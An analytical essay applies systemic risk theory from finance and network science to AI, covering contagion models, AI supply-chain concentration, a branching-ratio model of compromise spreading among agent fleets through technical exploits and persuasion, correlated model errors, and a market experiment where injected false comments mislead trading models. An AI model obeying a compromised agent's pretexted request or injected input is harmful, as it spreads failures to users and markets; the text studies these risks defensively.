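# Systemic risk theory from finance, ecology and complex systems, applied to AI

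## What makes a risk systemic, and what is the system when the subject is AI?

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system, rather than just one of its parts, stops performing its function. The term comes from finance, where the usual example is a bank run. Banks take deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lend the money out for years. A bank with 100 in deposits might hold 10 in cash and 90 in sound long-term loans that would fetch only 60 in a hurried sale. On a normal day, a few customers withdraw money and the cash covers them. If they all come at once, the bank can raise at most 70, and the last in the queue get nothing. A depositor who expects the others to run should therefore run too, even if she knows that every loan is good. The run can spread when customers of a neighboring bank see the queue and begin to worry about their own deposits.

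This can happen even when every bank is well run. Economists, ecologists, engineers and physicists have each built theories of how a whole system can fail when its parts look sound. Researchers now apply these theories to AI because many firms and programs rely on a small number of AI models. Whether the theories hold for AI depends a good deal on what we mean by "systemic" and "the system".

As Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh recount in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2026), George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott defined systemic risk, in one of the most cited definitions, as the breakdown of an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns of its components. Steven Schwarcz later emphasized a chain in which one event causes losses at one institution after another. These definitions differ in a case that matters for AI. If a thousand offices use the same model and it develops a fault,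 they can all fail in the same minute without any office harming another. This is common exposure, in which many parties depend on the same thing. Schwarcz describes contagion, in which failure passes from one party to another along a link between them. A definition that requires contagion would exclude the thousand offices.

Taken literally, Kaufman and Scott's wording also has a problem: it would exclude the 2008 crisis, which is widely treated as the standard example, because the financial system did not break down entirely. Defining the risk by lost function fits 2008 better, since a system can stop doing its job while most of its parts survive.

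Systematic risk sounds almost the same and means something else: risk that many parties share through a common factor, so that spreading one's holdings does not remove it. Suppose that each of *n* investments of equal size has a loss with a shared part of variance *c* and a private part of variance *p*, and that the private parts are independent of one another and of the shared part. The variance of the average loss is then

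*c* + *p*/*n*.

With *c* = 1 and *p* = 9 (again an illustration), one investment has a variance of 10 and a portfolio of a hundred has a variance of 1.09. Adding more investments cannot bring the variance below 1, and that floor is the systematic risk. A recession, for example, lowers almost every share price while the stock exchange keeps working. Conversely, a clearing house, the firm that stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees both sides, may fail for reasons specific to itself and cause a market to fail with it.

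A large loss is not necessarily systemic. If a fund loses billions on a bad bet and its lenders absorb the damage, the loss ends there. Whether a failure is systemic depends on how much others relied on the thing that failed.

European law uses the word "systemic" differently again. The EU's AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, and presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Digital Services Act lists kinds of harm that very large platforms must assess, such as the spread of illegal content and damage to elections. Hacker and colleagues object that the AI Act looks for the risk inside a component, while decades of research on finance looked for it in the interaction of components. The Act could therefore miss a smaller model deep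 inside critical infrastructure and cover a huge model that hardly anyone relies on. The objection seems right conceptually, because the theories from finance and ecology are about dependence, which is different from capability. A threshold of computing power may still be a workable rule for deciding whom to regulate, as Hacker and colleagues grant, and the Act's definition also requires that the harm can spread along the value chain.

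### Five sources of systemic risk, and eleven features of AI

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) oversees the EU financial system as a whole. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the ESRB's scientific advisory committee, traces systemic risk in finance to five sources.

A bank run illustrates liquidity mismatch, a source of systemic risk that arises when a bank owes money on demand but owns assets it cannot sell quickly. It also involves information sensitivity. Depositors normally have no reason to examine their bank, and the trouble starts when news gives them one.

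Common exposure can be direct, as when many banks hold the same kind of mortgage, or hidden, as when a bank's trading partner depends on a weak institution that the bank has never dealt with. Interconnectedness is about how institutions are linked. In a chain, a default hurts everyone further down the line. In a hub with spokes, the small institutions have no ties to one another but still suffer together when the hub is in trouble, so this is also a case of common exposure. Lack of substitutes means that a critical service has very few suppliers. The report's example, from outside banking, is a faulty software update from the security firm CrowdStrike that brought down millions of Windows machines, and people had to repair each one by hand.

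Leverage, the use of borrowed money, makes the swings larger. A hypothetical bank with 100 in assets, 95 of debt and 5 of its own money has assets worth twenty times its own funds. If the assets lose 2% of their value, the bank has 98 in assets and 3 of its own money. To get back to a ratio of twenty, it has to sell 38 in assets, leaving 60. If many banks sell at once, prices fall again and force more sales.

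Against these five sources the report sets eleven features that AI already has:

- difficulty of monitoring
- concentration among few providers
- uniformity of models
- excessive trust
- speed
- opacity that helps people conceal things
- malicious use
- false output
- dependence on past data
- unsettled legal status
- inscrutability

It adds two features that AI may come to have: self-awareness with loss of human control, and complete human reliance on AI. It then assesses whether each feature creates or amplifies each source of risk. Difficulty of monitoring is linked to all five sources, concentration and uniformity to four each, and unsettled legal status only to the lack of substitutes. A court could rule against a provider's use of training data and put its product out of service, and if only a handful of products exist, its users would have few alternatives.

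Cecchetti and colleagues know financial crises well, but their map shows plausible mechanisms, and its entries are only yes or no. They say that a feature of AI linked to two sources of systemic risk could be more dangerous than one linked to four. The executive summary, which began as a draft by Google's NotebookLM, nevertheless presents the features "in order of importance". Some entries are also better supported than others. High-speed trading has already helped cause flash crashes, which are sudden collapses in price, but prices recovered quickly and few institutions suffered. The case for speed as a systemic danger therefore depends on AI making more of the financial system react that fast. Cecchetti and colleagues also argue that none of these risks is inherent in AI and that all of them stem from choices about how to deploy it, so they propose changes in regulation and supervision.

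The five sources do not apply equally well outside finance. Common exposure, interconnectedness and lack of substitutes apply to any service people depend on. Liquidity mismatch and leverage describe balance sheets, and a hospital that uses a language model to sort its mail has nothing that corresponds to a deposit. Something like a bank run could occur if a large provider went down and its customers all turned in the same hour to a rival that had promised service on demand but could not add computing capacity that fast. This remains an analogy until somebody measures the spare capacity. Information sensitivity applies to AI more easily. Cecchetti and colleagues cite experiments in which people forgave algorithms less readily than humans after seeing an error, so the discovery of a flaw might lead many users to drop a model at the same time.

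### What finance took from ecology and engineering

Researchers have borrowed ideas about systemic risk from other fields before. In November 2007, a year before the worst of the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published a volume from a conference on systemic risk at which economists heard from ecologists and engineers. One part of it, *Systemic Risk in Ecology and Engineering* (2007), says the exchange is useful because engineered systems fail often enough to provide data, while economists have far fewer failures to study. It also distinguishes two ways to borrow. Researchers can apply another field's method, as they did when they used the mathematics of networks to study Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's payment system. They can also borrow an insight by analogy, which is easier but harder to check.

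Simon Levin, an ecologist at Princeton, supplied most of the analogies. He pointed out that complex systems respond out of proportion to their causes and can settle into more than one stable state. A clear lake that takes in too many nutrients may fill with algae, a state that is just as stable and much worse for most of what lived there. Reversing the change can require a different path from the one that led to it, a property called hysteresis. Levin also listed contagion and synchrony, the tendency of separate actors to fall into step. He warned that the phrase "complex adaptive system" should not reassure us, because the parts adapt and the whole may be worse off for it, as when an influenza virus gets better at infecting people. Nobody designed ecosystems, banking systems or the web of AI services as a whole to be robust.

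Some risk scholars argue that systemic risks in different domains are alike for mathematical reasons. They say these risks all cross borders, involve dense connections, have tipping points and depend partly on chance, and that each participant adds so little to the danger that nobody has much reason to change their behavior. They also look for a single ratio of what drives a system to what damps it. In a laser, this is the ratio of energy pumped in to light lost, and above a critical value ordinary light becomes a beam. For an economy, they suggest the ratio of private debt to output. But economists cannot derive from theory the debt ratio at which a crisis begins, whereas physicists can derive the laser's threshold.

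### The AI dependency network

The AI dependency network consists of the links by which users rely on applications, models, cloud services and chips. Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) describe the supply side in five layers in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements. Specialised chips are the bottom layer, followed by infrastructure (data centres and cloud services), then training data and the tools to handle it. These feed the fourth layer, foundation models, which are large general-purpose models on which developers build many applications. The applications are the top layer.

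Their scheme ends there because it describes an industry. Studying systemic risk requires two more layers, AI agents and users. AI agents are systems that take actions through tools over many steps, and they can call on models, applications and other agents. Users are the people and institutions whose work stops or goes wrong when something in a layer below them fails.

The lower layers of the AI supply chain have few major suppliers. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), a report by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, ranks chips as the most concentrated layer. It finds cloud services significantly concentrated too, with high costs for customers who want to switch. Some firms also operate across layers. Frost and colleagues find Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba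 in most or all of the five, while chipmakers such as TSMC keep to one. OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the most advanced models but sell little computing power or cloud service to others. At the end of 2025, the seven most valuable AI firms, all American, were together worth more than twice as much as the next thirteen. Market value is a poor measure of how much others depend on a firm's AI products, however, because it reflects everything the firm sells, including products such as telephones.

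A user can therefore have several suppliers and still have a single point of failure. For example, two banks might buy applications from different vendors that use different models, but both models might run in the same cloud. Neither bank has a contract with the cloud company, and both may be unaware of the overlap. Supervisors use the term "nth-party dependence" for reliance on a supplier's supplier or a company further up the chain. Open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone may download, reduce this dependence because an institution can run them on its own machines.

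This kind of link, service dependence, is visible in market data. The FSB cites a working paper by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao, who found that ChatGPT outages coincided with changes in trading volume, in the variability of returns and in the gap between buying and selling prices. Some traders evidently rely on the service, but it does not follow that the market was ever close to losing its function.

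Models can also be linked through shared training or data. Two models from rival companies may make the same mistakes because they learned from much the same text, even if the companies have no commercial tie. Using a second supplier protects against an outage but may not protect against these shared mistakes. This kind of link is also harder to notice, because a model that makes mistakes keeps running without an error message. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes how AI systems that supply one another with training data might all decline in quality as each learns from the others' errors.

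The remaining kind is messages between agents. An agent can pass a task, a claim or an instruction to another agent directly, or indirectly by changing something in the environment that the other agent reacts to. Darius and colleagues treat both as routes to group behavior that one could not predict from any single agent. A wrong belief or a bad order can spread this way even when each agent that receives it is working as its designers intended.

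The system at risk can be the AI network itself, whose function is to deliver AI services that work, or whatever the network serves, such as banking, medicine or the power supply. The first can fail without the second. An outage that stops every chatbot in a country is a failure of the AI network, but a hospital that can go back to paper for a day may hardly be affected. Darius and colleagues make a similar point about infrastructure: an attack on control devices could black out an electricity grid almost at once, while a gas network under the same attack would still have gas in its pipes. In finance, the FSB reported in October 2025 that institutions seemed to make only limited use of generative AI for critical functions so far. On that evidence, a failure of the AI network would not yet have meant a failure of the financial system, but this changes as reliance grows.

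### Four questions for a borrowed concept

At the New York conference, George Sugihara of the University of California at San Diego argued that an analogy between ecosystems and finance need not be perfect if the aim is to find hypotheses worth testing. Most of the ideas above would meet that low standard. To use a concept to explain or predict failures of AI, a researcher also has to identify what quantity changes, what couples the parts, where the threshold or feedback is, and whether any of this can be measured.

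All four have answers for the bank run. The quantity is the amount depositors withdraw. Depositors are coupled because they share a pool of cash and hear the same news. In the example above, the bank must start selling loans at a loss once withdrawals pass 10, and it cannot pay everyone once they pass 70. Each sign of trouble brings more people to the queue. Banks know their deposits and cash, and supervisors can demand the figures.

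The same questions show what is missing from a claim such as "AI agents could set off a cascade". The quantity might be the number of agents acting on a false message, and the coupling would be the messages. The threshold would depend on how many others each agent passes the message to and how often they believe it, and the claim gives neither. Data are scarce even where supervisors have looked. The FSB's early 2025 survey of its members received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collected data on how widely financial firms use AI, but only a few collected any on whether AI was causing correlated behaviour among those firms.

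## When do connections absorb a shock, and when do they spread it?

Banks lend to one another partly for protection. A bank that is short of cash for a week can borrow from another that has cash to spare, and both are safer than they would be alone. But the loan can also spread one bank's failure to the other. Whether such links make the whole system safer depends on the size of the shock and on what the links transmit.

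In 2000 Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale published one of the first formal models of how connections between banks absorb or spread a shock. In their model, banks in different regions hold deposits with one another, so that a region short of cash can draw on the rest. Allen and Gale found that these deposits could also carry an unexpected shock from region to region, as Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi recount in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015). They thought denser links would reduce the damage, because a failed bank's losses would fall on more creditors, but other economists concluded that a collapse becomes more likely as banks take on more trading partners.

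Gai and Kapadia (2010), in *Contagion in financial networks*, found that connections can both absorb shocks and spread them. In their model, contagion may be unlikely but can be extremely widespread when it happens, a tendency they call "robust yet fragile". Suppose a bank has lent 12 and can afford to lose 2. If it lent everything to one borrower, that borrower's failure could ruin it. If it lent 1.2 to each of ten borrowers, it would survive any one failure even if it recovered nothing, but two such failures would cost it 2.4 and ruin it. Spreading the loans therefore makes a cascade hard to start, but once several banks have failed, a bank with many borrowers is likely to have lent to more than one of them.

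According to the survey *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020), a "robust yet fragile" network withstands some types of shock but not others. It therefore makes little sense to call a network robust without naming the type of shock.

### Four banks and a payment rule

To follow a failure through a network, we need a rule for what a failing bank pays. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, supplied the standard one. A bank pays its debts in full if it can. If it can't, its owners get nothing and its creditors share what it has in proportion to what it owes each of them. But a bank's payments depend on what others pay it, and those payments may depend on its own. Eisenberg and Noe proved that there is always a set of payments that satisfies the rule for every bank at once, and that under mild conditions there is only one.

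Acemoglu and colleagues add senior debts, such as deposits and wages, which a bank must pay before it pays other banks. Let *c* be the cash a bank has left after its senior debts (negative if it cannot cover them), *r* what it receives from other banks and *d* what it owes them. It then pays the other banks

min(*d*, *c* + *r*), or nothing if *c* + *r* is negative.

In a hypothetical system of four banks, each owes the others 12 in total, is owed 12 by them, and has 2 in cash after senior debts. If Bank 1 loses 5, it falls 3 short on its senior debts. It has to cover that shortfall from the 12 it receives, so it can pay the other banks only 9, and they lose 3 in total.

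If each of the four banks owes 4 to each of the others, each of bank 1's creditors loses 1 and covers it from its 2 in cash, so only bank 1 defaults. In a ring, bank 1 owes all 12 to bank 2, bank 2 owes 12 to bank 3, and so on back to bank 1. Bank 2 takes the whole loss of 3 and defaults, but bank 3 loses only 1 and survives. If the banks form two separate pairs, bank 2 also defaults and pays bank 1 less, which leaves bank 1 with less to pay bank 2. Their payments to each other keep shrinking until bank 1 pays nothing. Banks 3 and 4 are unaffected.

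With a loss of 9 instead of 5, bank 1 is 7 short on its senior debts. When every bank is linked to every other, each of the other three at first loses 2⅓, slightly more than it has. They then pay less to bank 1 and to one another, and the shortfalls grow until each of the three pays only 6 of the 12 it owes and bank 1 pays nothing. The loss also travels all the way round the ring, but in the pairs it still stops at bank 2.

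| Network | Defaults after a loss of 5 | Defaults after a loss of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| All four banks linked | 1 | 4 |
| Ring | 2 | 4 |
| Two separate pairs | 2 | 2 |

The ranking changes at a loss of 8, which is the spare cash of all four banks together. Dense links let the banks use all of that cash to cover a loss, which is enough if the loss is below 8. If the loss is larger, the cash runs out and dense links drain every bank. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, in general, the threshold is the number of banks times the spare cash of each. Past the threshold, the fully linked network goes from the most stable to as fragile as the ring, and networks whose parts are only weakly tied to one another do better. If several banks suffer a loss of the same size, the threshold for each loss is the total spare cash divided by the number of banks hit. In the example, two losses of 5 would therefore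 be past the threshold, even though a single loss of 5 is not.

The pairs do better in the table partly because senior creditors, whom the table leaves out, bear more of the loss. After the loss of 9, banks 1 and 2 lose their combined 4 in cash, and bank 1's senior creditors, who may be its depositors, lose the other 5. In the fully linked network the senior creditors lose only 1, so they may prefer it. Acemoglu and colleagues measure the benefit to society as a whole, so a loss to depositors that spares another bank the same loss cancels out, but every default reduces the total because it destroys a project that would have paid off later.

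The result also depends on banks owing each other large amounts. If each bank owed the others only 1 in total, none could lose more than 1 through its links, and bank 1 would fail alone in all three networks. It depends, too, on debt being one-sided, since a bank in trouble pays less than it owes but a bank that does well never pays more. If gains and losses passed along the links equally, the ring would be as stable as the other networks.

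### Divided losses and copied errors

Some links in the AI dependency network do divide a burden as debt does. When a model provider goes down, its customers' requests can move to other providers. In another made-up example, four providers each handle 12 units of work and have room for 5 more. If one fails and its work is spread equally over the other three, each takes on 4 and keeps running. If all the work goes to a single backup, the backup fails too and sends 24 units to the next provider, until all four are down. If each provider has room for only 3 more, even the equal spread brings down all four, whereas without any backup only the first would have failed. As with the banks, sharing the load equally makes the outcome worse once the shock is too large for the spare capacity. This assumes that an overloaded provider fails completely. A provider that turns away the excess can stop the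 cascade, but the customers it refuses lose service.

Unlike a financial loss, a false statement or a malicious instruction is not diluted when it spreads to more recipients. An agent that sends one to ten other agents sends each of them a complete copy, and the tenth copy is as harmful as the first. There is therefore no range of small shocks in which more links help by themselves, so Acemoglu and colleagues' threshold does not carry over to messages between agents. More links can help only if the recipients use them, for example to compare several sources before acting. A fault in a shared model can affect its users even if there are no links between them.

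The branching ratio, *n*, is a better guide here. It is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. One failure leads to *n* more on average, those lead to *n*² more, and so on. If *n* is below 1, the average size of the whole cascade, counting the first failure, is

1 + *n* + *n*² + … = 1/(1 − *n*).

A cascade with a branching ratio of 0.5 averages 2 failures, including the first, and one with a ratio of 0.9 averages 10. When the ratio is close to 1, a small change in how readily errors pass on greatly changes the average total. Cascades with the same ratio also vary widely in size. If the number of further failures each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent chance events, about 41% of cascades with a ratio of 0.9 end with the first failure, while a few involve far more than 10.

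When *n* is above 1, the sum has no limit. Some cascades still die out early by chance, but the others stop only when they run out of new agents to reach.

### A contagion threshold for fleets of agents

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve researchers, applies this reasoning to a fleet of AI agents. Each agent has on average *c* randomly placed links to others, and a compromised agent compromises each agent it is linked to with probability *q*. The branching ratio is then *cq*. This is a percolation problem. If we keep each link with probability *q* and delete the rest, the outbreak reaches the agents that still have a path to the first compromised one.

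In a very large fleet with *cq* below 1, an outbreak reaches a negligible share of the agents. Above 1, it can reach a share *S* that solves

*S* = 1 − e<sup>−*cqS*</sup>.

The exponential term is the chance that none of an agent's working links leads to a compromised agent. At a branching ratio of 2, *S* is about 80%. *S* is also the chance that a randomly chosen first agent sets off the large outbreak. Nagaraj and Lee simulated fleets of 4,000 agents and found shares very close to the formula's values. This supports their mathematics but does not show that real fleets behave this way.

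Splitting the fleet into isolated segments limits how far a fault can spread. At a branching ratio of 2, four equal segments reduce the largest outbreak from 80% of the fleet to 20%, and sixteen reduce it to 5%. This protection depends on the fault starting in only one segment, so an attacker who can compromise one agent in every segment can still cause an outbreak across 80% of the fleet.

In Nagaraj and Lee's model, a compromise can spread between agents through two channels. The first is technical, such as shared credentials or a shared tool. The second is persuasion, where a compromised agent asks another agent to do something in words that make the request look authorised, and the second agent does it with its own legitimate permissions. If each agent can address *c′* others on average and each accepts with probability *p*, the combined branching ratio is *cq* + *c′p*. With 0.8 from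 the technical channel and 0.4 from persuasion, the total is 1.2 and an outbreak can reach 31% of the fleet. An operator who checked only the technical links would see a ratio below 1 and think the fleet was safe. Segmenting only those links may not help either, because persuasion can carry the outbreak across segments if its own branching ratio is above 1.

Adding the two channels is a strong assumption, as Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge. It means that an agent that has only been persuaded can also spread the technical compromise. If it can pass on only the persuasion, the threshold depends on the larger of the two numbers. Both 0.8 and 0.4 are below 1, so the fleet in the example would be safe. Nagaraj and Lee think the additive version usually fits agents that share a workspace, because the harmful act is often to write something that other agents will read. That seems plausible for a shared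 code repository, but less so for agents that exchange only short messages.

The two channels also call for different defenses. An exploit that works on one model often fails on another, so using different models lowers *q*. A persuasive pretext is about the task, so it may work on many models, though this needs testing. To lower *p*, designers can make sure that an agent can distinguish its own user's instructions from those of other agents, and that a request from another agent never carries the user's authority.

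All the numbers in the paper are illustrative. Researchers would have to measure *c*, *q* and the other parameters in working fleets to know whether any fleet is near the threshold. Nagaraj and Lee call this calibration the central open problem.

Nagaraj and Lee describe an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) that offers some evidence on how readily language models follow one another. It repeated a classic study of herding among financial professionals, using language models instead of people. Each participant received a private signal about an asset's value and had to weigh it against what others had done. The models followed their private signal in 61–97% of cases, compared with 46–51% for the humans. Cascades, in which participants ignore their own information and follow the crowd, made up 0–9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the humans'. Models told to maximise profit began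 to join cascades when doing so was profitable, but they passed up most of these chances. They also joined more unprofitable cascades.

This is mildly reassuring about agents acting on their own, and it shows that instructions matter. In another version, Hansen and Lee swapped the colors of the labels, so that red meant good news and green meant bad, and left the information otherwise the same. About a quarter of all decisions became plain errors. Nagaraj and Lee take this as evidence that the acceptance probability *p* is not negligible. I would put less weight on it, because a misleading color is very different from a request by another agent. The experiment measures how agents trade on what they see. To measure *p*, researchers would need to give one agent a false claim or a bad instruction and count how many others act on it.

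### Hubs and networks that depend on each other

Many real networks have strong hubs, unlike Nagaraj and Lee's random network. In a scale-free network, the number of nodes with *k* links falls as a power of *k*, so most nodes have few links and a few have very many. Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási showed in 2000 that such networks stay connected when nodes fail at random but break up quickly when an attacker removes the hubs.

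A network of 100 computers joined at random, 90 with 2 links each and 10 hubs with 20 each, is cruder than a scale-free network but shows the same effect. Following a link leads to a hub more often than not, and the computer reached has about 10.5 further links on average. A large part of the network stays connected as long as that figure is above 1. If 10 computers fail at random, the figure falls to about 9.4 and little changes. If an attacker removes the 10 hubs, it falls to about 0.5 and the network breaks into small pieces.

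The lesson is reversed for contagion, because a bad instruction also needs a connected network to spread. In this network, the threshold for spread is a transmission probability of about 10% per link. It would be 26% if the same number of links were placed at random, with no hubs. A fleet in which one agent assigns work to dozens of others may therefore be much easier to infect than its average number of links suggests, but operators also know to put their best checks on that agent.

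Networks can also depend on one another. Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues modeled this in 2010 with two networks in which every node needs a partner in the other to work. When some nodes in the first network fail, their partners in the second stop working. This cuts other nodes in the second network off from its main body, so they stop too, along with their partners in the first, and the process repeats until no more nodes fail. With an average of four links per node, a single random network keeps a large connected part until 75% of its nodes have failed, but two such networks that depend on each other collapse once about 39% of the nodes in one of them fail. At that point, the share of nodes still working together drops abruptly from about 31% to almost none. Hubs, which protect a single network from random failures, may make this kind of collapse more likely.

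Shur-Ofry, in *A Networks-of-Networks Perspective on AI Policy* (2024), uses Italy's blackout of September 2003 as a real example of a shock spreading between networks. The loss of power caused internet failures, which disabled a control system that supervised the grid, and this made the power failure worse. Railways, healthcare and financial services also went down. Shur-Ofry argues that AI regulation misses this danger when it sorts systems by field of use. Errors from a language model in a search engine or an email program, neither of which the law clearly treats as high-risk, could spread to hospitals or transport. Shur-Ofry therefore argues that regulators should consider how connected a system is when they assess its risk.

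That is sensible advice, but the Italian case supports it only in part. A control system stops when it loses power, whereas a false sentence in an email has no effect until someone downstream believes it, so its spread is closer to Nagaraj and Lee's model than to Buldyrev's. Buldyrev's model of interdependent networks is a better fit for electricity and data centers. Data centers already need the grid. If grid operators came to need AI services to run it, a failure could pass back and forth between the two, as happened in Italy. As long as the dependence runs only one way, a blackout can take down the AI service, but the damage does not spread back to the grid.

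### Does "contagion" hide human choices?

*Measuring, modeling, and managing systemic risk* (2019), an article in the Journal of Risk Research, argues that words such as "contagion" and "toxic" make a financial crisis sound like a natural hazard, even though people created the risky products and decided to buy them. If we describe a crisis as a disease, we can easily treat it as a technical problem and forget who was responsible.

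The article also argues that models from the natural sciences work for car traffic because roads and rules leave drivers few options, but that they can miss a single decision that changes the outcome. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, three senior officers on a Soviet submarine considered launching nuclear torpedoes because they believed they were under attack. Only one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, voted against it. A model could have assigned a probability to his decision, but it would not have shown which way he would decide.

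One reply is that people can use network models to take responsibility. If the pattern of links creates the danger, regulators and firms can use measures such as DebtRank to find the institutions that contribute most to the risk, then redesign the network around them. In simulations, deliberately removing certain nodes after an attack, before the failures spread, made the cascade much smaller. The article accepts that this can be promising but doubts that it addresses the underlying problem, since societies often create new risks while managing old ones.

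The objection is right about the word, but it weakens the mathematics less. Unlike the infectiousness of a virus, the branching ratio for AI agents depends on operators' choices. Operators decide which agents may address each other, what permissions they have and which actions need a person's approval. Hansen and Lee's results suggest that even an agent's willingness to follow the crowd depends partly on its instructions. Someone is therefore responsible when the ratio is above 1, but individual operators may have little reason to lower it. Nagaraj and Lee show that when each operator weighs only its own losses, all of them spend too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows with the harm that one operator's failure does to the others.

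## What changes when many users share the same model?

Cutting the links between computers would not have prevented the CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024 (the ESRB's report misdates it to 2025). CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside the Windows operating system. The company sent out an update that made the software try to read a 21st input value when there were only 20, and Windows machines that received it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had failed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was much larger than this share suggests because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, hospitals and banks.

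The extent of the crash depended on how many machines received the same update. No computer passed the failure to another, so the branching ratio was zero, and a model of contagion would have predicted a single failed machine. A company that changes a hosted AI model can create the same situation, because everyone using the current version gets the change at once. Nagaraj and Lee treat a bad update as a common shock to a fleet of agents and show that adding more agents does not dilute it.

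### Why the shared error does not average out

Suppose that *N* users each rely on an estimate from a model. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two users have correlation ρ. The variance of the total error is the sum of *N* variances, each σ², and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, each ρσ². Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average error:

(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as *N* grows, because the users' private errors cancel out. The second term stays the same, because every new user has the same shared error. It sets a floor on the variance, as systematic risk does for a portfolio. With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the variance is 0.55 for ten users and 0.5005 for a thousand. If the errors were independent, it would be 0.1 for ten users.

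We can also ask how many independent estimates would be as good as *N* correlated ones. The answer is

*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ),

which never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of users is worth more than two independent ones.

The floor matters most when individual actions add up, as when many trades move one price. If each mistake harms only the user who makes it, correlation leaves the expected total harm unchanged but makes the harm more likely to come all at once. That would be a problem for an insurer that covers many of the users.

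### Seven models and a simulated market

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, looked for this floor in the trades of language models. They gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied in price trend, volatility, analysts' views and the gap between an asset's price and its true value. A trader who knows that a share priced at 100 is worth 120 has a good reason to buy it. Ross and colleagues therefore estimated how strongly each model reacted to the gap, and studied the part of its trades that this reaction did not explain.

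They found that the unexplained parts were more correlated between more capable models. This held whether they measured capability by MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, or by Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. Whether two models came from the same provider made no significant difference. Averaging could only about halve the variance of the unexplained part, from about 0.021 for a single model to about 0.010, no matter how many models were averaged.

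Ross and colleagues conclude that buying from more providers does not address the main cause of the correlation. Their evidence for this is thin, because their appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three same-company pairs out of 21. A sample this small could easily miss a real effect of sharing a provider. A higher correlation also does not necessarily mean a higher floor, since the floor is ρσ² and better models may have a smaller σ². The unexplained part of a trade is not always a mistake either, since, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge, it can include sensible responses to other information.

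They then simulated a market for one asset, whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders were language models, and the rest traded at random. As the share of language models grew, the price followed the true value more closely. With only language models trading, the average error was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but reacted least to mispricing. The models' similar behavior helped in this market because they were mostly right.

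In another version, every model received eight comments per round claiming that the stated fair value was 25–30% too high and telling it to trade on the lower figure. The average pricing error now rose with the share of language models, and in markets with only language models it was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders moved the price toward the true value, compared with 54% of Haiku's and 68% of Gemini's. When the comments were neutral, all three models' orders always moved the price toward the true value.

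This shows that shared false information can turn helpful traders into harmful ones, but it is weak evidence of how likely that is in a real market. Ross and colleagues ran each condition only three or five times, with one asset and one kind of language model at a time. They also gave the commentary to every model, whereas real traders read different sources, and some would profit by betting against a false story. The experiment partly measures whether models follow an instruction in their input, and a mixture of models might have followed it too. The trades also changed the price that every model saw next, and such feedback is itself a source of risk.

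### How often do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of exam questions with three wrong options each, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice would give 33%, although that baseline is probably too low because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More accurate models had more similar errors, as in the trading study. Models from the same company also agreed more often on wrong answers, by about 2 percentage points on this set and 7 on another. Ross and colleagues found no such provider effect, but Kim and colleagues' result is better evidence because they compared far more pairs of models.

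Different companies may also offer the same model under different names. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

Other studies have measured how much several models add beyond a single model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studied models that judge other models' answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied models that made rough estimates of quantities. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The table shows the results. The last figure for the forecasts comes from applying the formula above to the reported correlation.

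| Study | Answers combined | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 judges | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 judges | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 30 estimates by different models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 forecasts | 0.77 | 1.2 |

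The rows cover different tasks and kinds of error, so their order means little. In every case, though, the group of models was equivalent to a much smaller number of independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. An average can also obscure whether mistakes are shared by most judges or concentrated in a small group, and Hossain and colleagues found that these two patterns call for different voting rules.

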